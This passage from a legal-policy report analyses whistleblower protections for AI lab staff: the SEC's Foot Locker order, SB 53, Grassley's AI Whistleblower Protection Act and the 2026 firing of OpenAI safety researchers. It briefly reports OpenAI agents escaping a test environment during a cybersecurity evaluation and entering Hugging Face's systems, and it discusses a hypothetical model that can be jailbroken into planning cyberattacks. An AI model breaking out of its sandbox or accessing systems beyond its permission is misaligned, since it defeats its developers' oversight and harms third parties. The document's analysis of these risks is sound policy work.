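The SEC's order against a shoe retailer, *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), is the best recent guide to how the agency might treat OpenAI. In the order, dated 22 May, the SEC found that between July 2020 and June 2024 about 148 departing employees had signed separation agreements that waived their right to whistleblower awards. They included senior executives and finance and legal staff, who are well placed to notice securities violations. Foot Locker paid $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement.

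Foot Locker's agreements expressly allowed employees to file a charge with the SEC or take part in its investigations. But to receive severance pay, they had to give up "any award of monetary or other benefits" that resulted. The SEC found that this condition violated Rule 21F-17(a), although it knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced the waiver or the waiver had kept someone from reporting.

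The order was the first of its kind under Paul Atkins, who had succeeded Gensler as SEC chair in 2025. Two law firms interpreted it differently. Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) saw clear continuity with the Gensler years and expected the agency to keep bringing such cases. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) called it the first such settlement since January 2025 and advised that the current SEC may be less active but will still pursue clauses that its staff see as clear violations. Debevoise's reading fits the record better, since the SEC reached only one such settlement in sixteen months, while Troutman itself describes a steady stream of cases under Gensler.

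Much of the order is unfavourable to OpenAI. Naming the SEC in its carve-out did not excuse Foot Locker's award waiver, and OpenAI's General Release did not name the SEC. Foot Locker also paid a penalty even though it had started to remove the waiver in March 2024, before SEC staff contacted it. Troutman wrote that Foot Locker had finished by then, while Debevoise wrote that some forms stayed in use until the staff made contact in June. The order gives no date for the contact, but it credits Foot Locker with acting promptly afterwards, which suggests that some work remained. If OpenAI had corrected all its agreements before it heard from the SEC, it could ask for more lenient treatment than Foot Locker received.

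The two waivers are worded similarly only in part. Foot Locker's employees gave up personal relief even if an agency sought it on their behalf, which is close to what OpenAI's departing employees gave up in paragraph 5. Foot Locker also made its employees waive any award from a charge they filed themselves, but OpenAI's 2024 release had no equivalent sentence. SEC staff, whom Debevoise expects to concentrate on clear violations, might therefore see OpenAI's clause as a weaker case, unless Kohn's unpublished exhibits contain a broader one. The order deals only with award waivers, so it does not support Kohn's other three allegations.

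The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* reported that the whistleblowers had asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. The Foot Locker penalty appears to have been set that way. The SEC did not explain how it reached the figure, but Debevoise thought $1,000 per agreement might become a benchmark. At that rate, 300 exit agreements would cost OpenAI $300,000. The SEC could pay the whistleblowers an award only if it counted more than 1,000 agreements, because the sanctions must exceed $1 million. The total would depend heavily on whether the SEC objected to the agreements that all new staff signed or only to the exit agreements.

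A single case is weak evidence of a fixed rate, and the SEC has sometimes sought far larger penalties. At the J.P. Morgan rate of about $50,000 per known signer, the penalty for the same 300 agreements would be $15 million. The lower figure is more plausible for OpenAI because J.P. Morgan was a regulated broker with a stricter clause, and it would be a very small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The findings in an order and any duty to notify former staff would matter more than the penalty, although Foot Locker's order did not require such notices.

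OpenAI would also find it easier to settle now than in 2024. Four days before the Foot Locker order, the SEC dropped its long-standing rule barring companies that settle from publicly denying its findings. OpenAI could pay a small penalty and keep saying its agreements were lawful. It could also refuse to settle and challenge the SEC's reading of the whistleblower rule. Troutman pointed out that no court had ruled on that reading by May 2026.

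## Whether whistleblower law covers warnings about AI danger, 2024 to 2026

If the SEC granted all the whistleblowers' requests, OpenAI's staff could more easily report possible securities violations to the agency. But they would gain little protection for warning that a model is dangerous, because Rule 21F-17(a) covers only reports about securities law.

### A dangerous model that may break no law

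*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) illustrates the gap with an invented case. In a routine safety test, a company finds that its new model can, with some jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to evade, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, consider it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, and doubt that an engineer who reported the results to a government agency and lost their job would have any legal recourse.

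The false statements might give the engineer a reason to go to the SEC. The ban on securities fraud applies to private companies as well as listed ones, so a private lab that lies about its safety tests while raising money may be breaking it. The lie has to be material, which means a reasonable investor would consider it important. A test result that could delay a major release probably qualifies, while a disagreement among researchers about how to read an evaluation may not. The engineer doesn't need proof, because the SEC's rules require only a reasonable belief that a violation is possible.

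Now suppose the company says nothing about its tests, or tells investors that the model could help hackers and that it will release it anyway. The model is just as dangerous, but the company hasn't misled investors. Silence alone is generally not securities fraud, and neither is a reckless decision that investors know about, so the engineer has nothing to report that the SEC can act on. Even if the company lied, the SEC could penalise it for misleading investors but could not make it withdraw the model.

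### Protection from retaliation

Rule 21F-17(a) deals with obstacles to reporting, such as restrictive contracts. An employee fired for reporting usually has to rely on other laws, and Congress has never passed a general whistleblower protection law for the private sector. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, federal statutes instead protect workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, or people who report on particular subjects.

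The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report securities violations, including staff of private companies, and entitles those who win in court to reinstatement and double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that employees can sue under the Act's anti-retaliation provision only if they have reported to the SEC, because the Act defines a whistleblower that way. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had reported suspected securities violations only to senior managers before the company fired him. Under this ruling, an engineer who takes a concern to a manager first, as many conscientious employees would, has no Dodd-Frank claim if the company fires them before they report to the SEC.

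The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects reports made internally, to federal agencies or to Congress, but it mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that it may protect staff of listed AI companies if their disclosure concerns securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. OpenAI's confidential filing of June 2026 did not by itself bring its staff under the Act, but a completed share offering would. The Act would then protect an OpenAI engineer who told a manager that the company was misleading shareholders about a model's safety, even if the engineer had not first written to the SEC. It would not protect an engineer who warned that a model was dangerous if the company had told shareholders the truth about it.

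For most people who build frontier models, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is more useful than either federal law. It forbids retaliation against employees who report a suspected violation of federal, state or local law to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. It would cover an internal report like Somers's, even at a private company. But the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law.

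A few states go further. Illinois protects any employee who discloses, in good faith, an activity that poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, and New York has a similar rule. Where no statute applies, a judge may still rule that a dismissal violated public policy, but an employee cannot easily predict this before speaking up. Sharing documents adds a further risk, because federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sends test results to an agency purely because the model is dangerous could face a lawsuit.

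The size of the gap depends on how often a dangerous decision also breaks a law. Kohn's 2024 letter took a broad view of existing law, relying on the obstruction of justice provision as well as the SEC rule. This view has some merit, because AI companies make many public claims about safety, and a false one may breach consumer protection law even if no investor relied on it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, and California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. An employee with evidence relevant to either inquiry may well be able to present it as evidence of a violation.

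Bullock and Arnold have the better argument about new kinds of danger, where an engineer would have to guess how a court will later apply an old law. They give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. Its legality was unclear at first, and the courts did not settle the legal position of its successors until 2005. Even the National Whistleblower Center, which Kohn helped to found, wants a new statute. It was one of 22 groups that wrote to the Senate in support of Senator Chuck Grassley's AI bill, according to his office.

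### California's SB 53

California extended whistleblower protection to some warnings about AI danger with SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI met both thresholds by January 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

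The law helps whistleblowers largely by placing new duties on companies, because staff can report a breach of any of them. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reasonably believes the company has breached one of these duties and tells the government. An OpenAI employee who knows that a published statement about catastrophic risk is false no longer has to show that it misled an investor.

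SB 53 also protects some warnings when nobody has broken a law, but only if they come from "covered employees". These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI observes that this could include a large share of a lab's staff, such as everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of its safety team. The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

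- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Bullock and Arnold's engineer would probably fail this test because the expected damage is far below a billion dollars and a human attacker would be directing the model. The company's false statements might not violate SB 53 either, unless they were about catastrophic risk as the law defines it or about the company's compliance with its own framework.

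The threshold could also have excluded someone who foresaw a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had identified the risk and told a government body beforehand. SB 53's list includes autonomous cyberattacks, but the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough.

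The bill's whistleblower provisions do not cover contractors at all. An amendment removed them, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The omission is significant because AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the employee who made the report every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. Covered employees may use this process if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation uses a stricter standard, "reasonable cause to believe". An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the process correctly and still have no claim if the company identified and punished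 them.

The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. The smaller fine would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A lawsuit by the employee, who can seek damages, a court order and legal fees, is a greater risk. It is also unclear what a properly made warning would achieve, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

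### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House. Under the Senate bill, staff could report any violation of federal law connected with AI. They could also report a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and security lapses that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art system.

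The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees for decades, and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold's engineer would very probably qualify, since a reasonable belief is enough.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
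| Status | In force since January 2026 | Bill |
| People | Safety-related staff for dangers; all employees for violations | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Danger | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | "Substantial and specific" danger |
| Recipients outside the company | State attorney general and federal authorities; other government agencies for violations | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
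| Contracts | Developers may not use them to prevent covered reports | No contract may waive the rights or require arbitration first |
| Remedies | Damages, court orders and legal fees; state fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

The bill's ban on waivers would have prevented OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement from removing the rights the bill creates, despite the waiver of whistleblowing claims in paragraph 6 of the General Release. But the bill would not have freed Kokotajlo to criticise OpenAI in public, because it does not protect disclosures to the press.

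Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward for a successful tip and sets up no office to receive reports, although the Institute for Law & AI had recommended a formal reporting process. It also protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. The federal immunity does not clearly cover disclosing trade secrets about a danger that breaks no law, so an employer might argue that such a disclosure is unlawful.

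AIWI supports the bill but notes that it covers former employees and independent contractors and "stops there", whereas best practice would protect a wider group. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill would not protect people who report highly speculative fears. They accept some limits because an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor.

The bill already applies to almost any employer whose business uses AI, not just to AI developers. It would protect a bank employee who reported that lending software broke federal law. This breadth could provoke opposition from other industries, although Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial resistance from business by June 2025.

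### The 2026 amendment to the defence bill

Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, so he could not bring it to a committee vote himself. On 24 June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes.

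The Congressional Record (2026) lists the proposal as amendment 6115, "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators had not voted on it but could take it up later. It was one of more than 200 amendments filed that day, most of which were unlikely to get a vote of their own.

Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They wrote that it improved on the original bill by covering contractors and providing meaningful remedies, but the 2025 text already did both. They still saw significant gaps in the drafts, which they thought did not address all the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet.

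By 15 October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Congress had still not finished on 17 November, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged it to pass the bill without new restrictions on the AI chip industry. The whistleblower amendment was still a proposal at that point, and to become law it would have to pass a Senate vote or have the support of the negotiators who reconcile the two versions.

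Congress could also weaken existing protection. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) described a draft federal law that would override state laws on AI model development, including California's, for three years. General state laws would survive, so section 1102.5 would probably stay in force, but employees could lose SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk. The overall effect on employees would depend on what protection the federal law offered instead.

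### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in autumn 2026 raised the question of whether any law protects employees who contact a private safety group. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, including some about the architecture of its infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nolan.

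The researchers deny this. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary (Koch et al., 2026), quotes a letter in which they said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". This is plausible at least for Korbak, who says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Wang said she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

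Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information was involved. The law on outside contact is clearer. Bullock, quoted by Nolan, said he knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups, and thought the law probably should not protect them. The statutes support his first point. Dodd-Frank requires a report to the SEC, while Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect reports to public authorities or within the company. Grassley's bill has the same limit.

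Whether the law should stay this way is more debatable. Outside researchers may understand a technical warning better than an agency, and the Right to Warn signatories asked for a way to reach a suitable independent organisation. Congress could limit the risk to trade secrets by protecting disclosures only to government-approved evaluators, but Grassley's bill does not do this.

The researchers might have a stronger case over what they said inside OpenAI. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported their claim that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes. If one of them had told a manager about a suspected violation of law, or had warned of a catastrophic risk as a covered employee, California law would have forbidden OpenAI to fire them for it. Once an employee shows that such a report contributed to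 the dismissal, the employer must prove it would have fired them anyway.

The House Democrats who wrote to Altman about the dismissals called the three "apparent whistleblowers". On the facts known so far, it is doubtful that they legally qualify as whistleblowers. The lawmakers also raised a case that fits the term better. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to Constantin, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

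Such internal warnings would qualify under SB 53 only if the employees worked on the relevant risks and had reason to expect a catastrophe, or if they reported a breach of the law. Grassley's bill would require only a reasonable belief that OpenAI was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and it would also have let employees take the same concern directly to any member of Congress. The lawmakers asked OpenAI 11 sets of questions but could not compel a reply because they were in the minority party.
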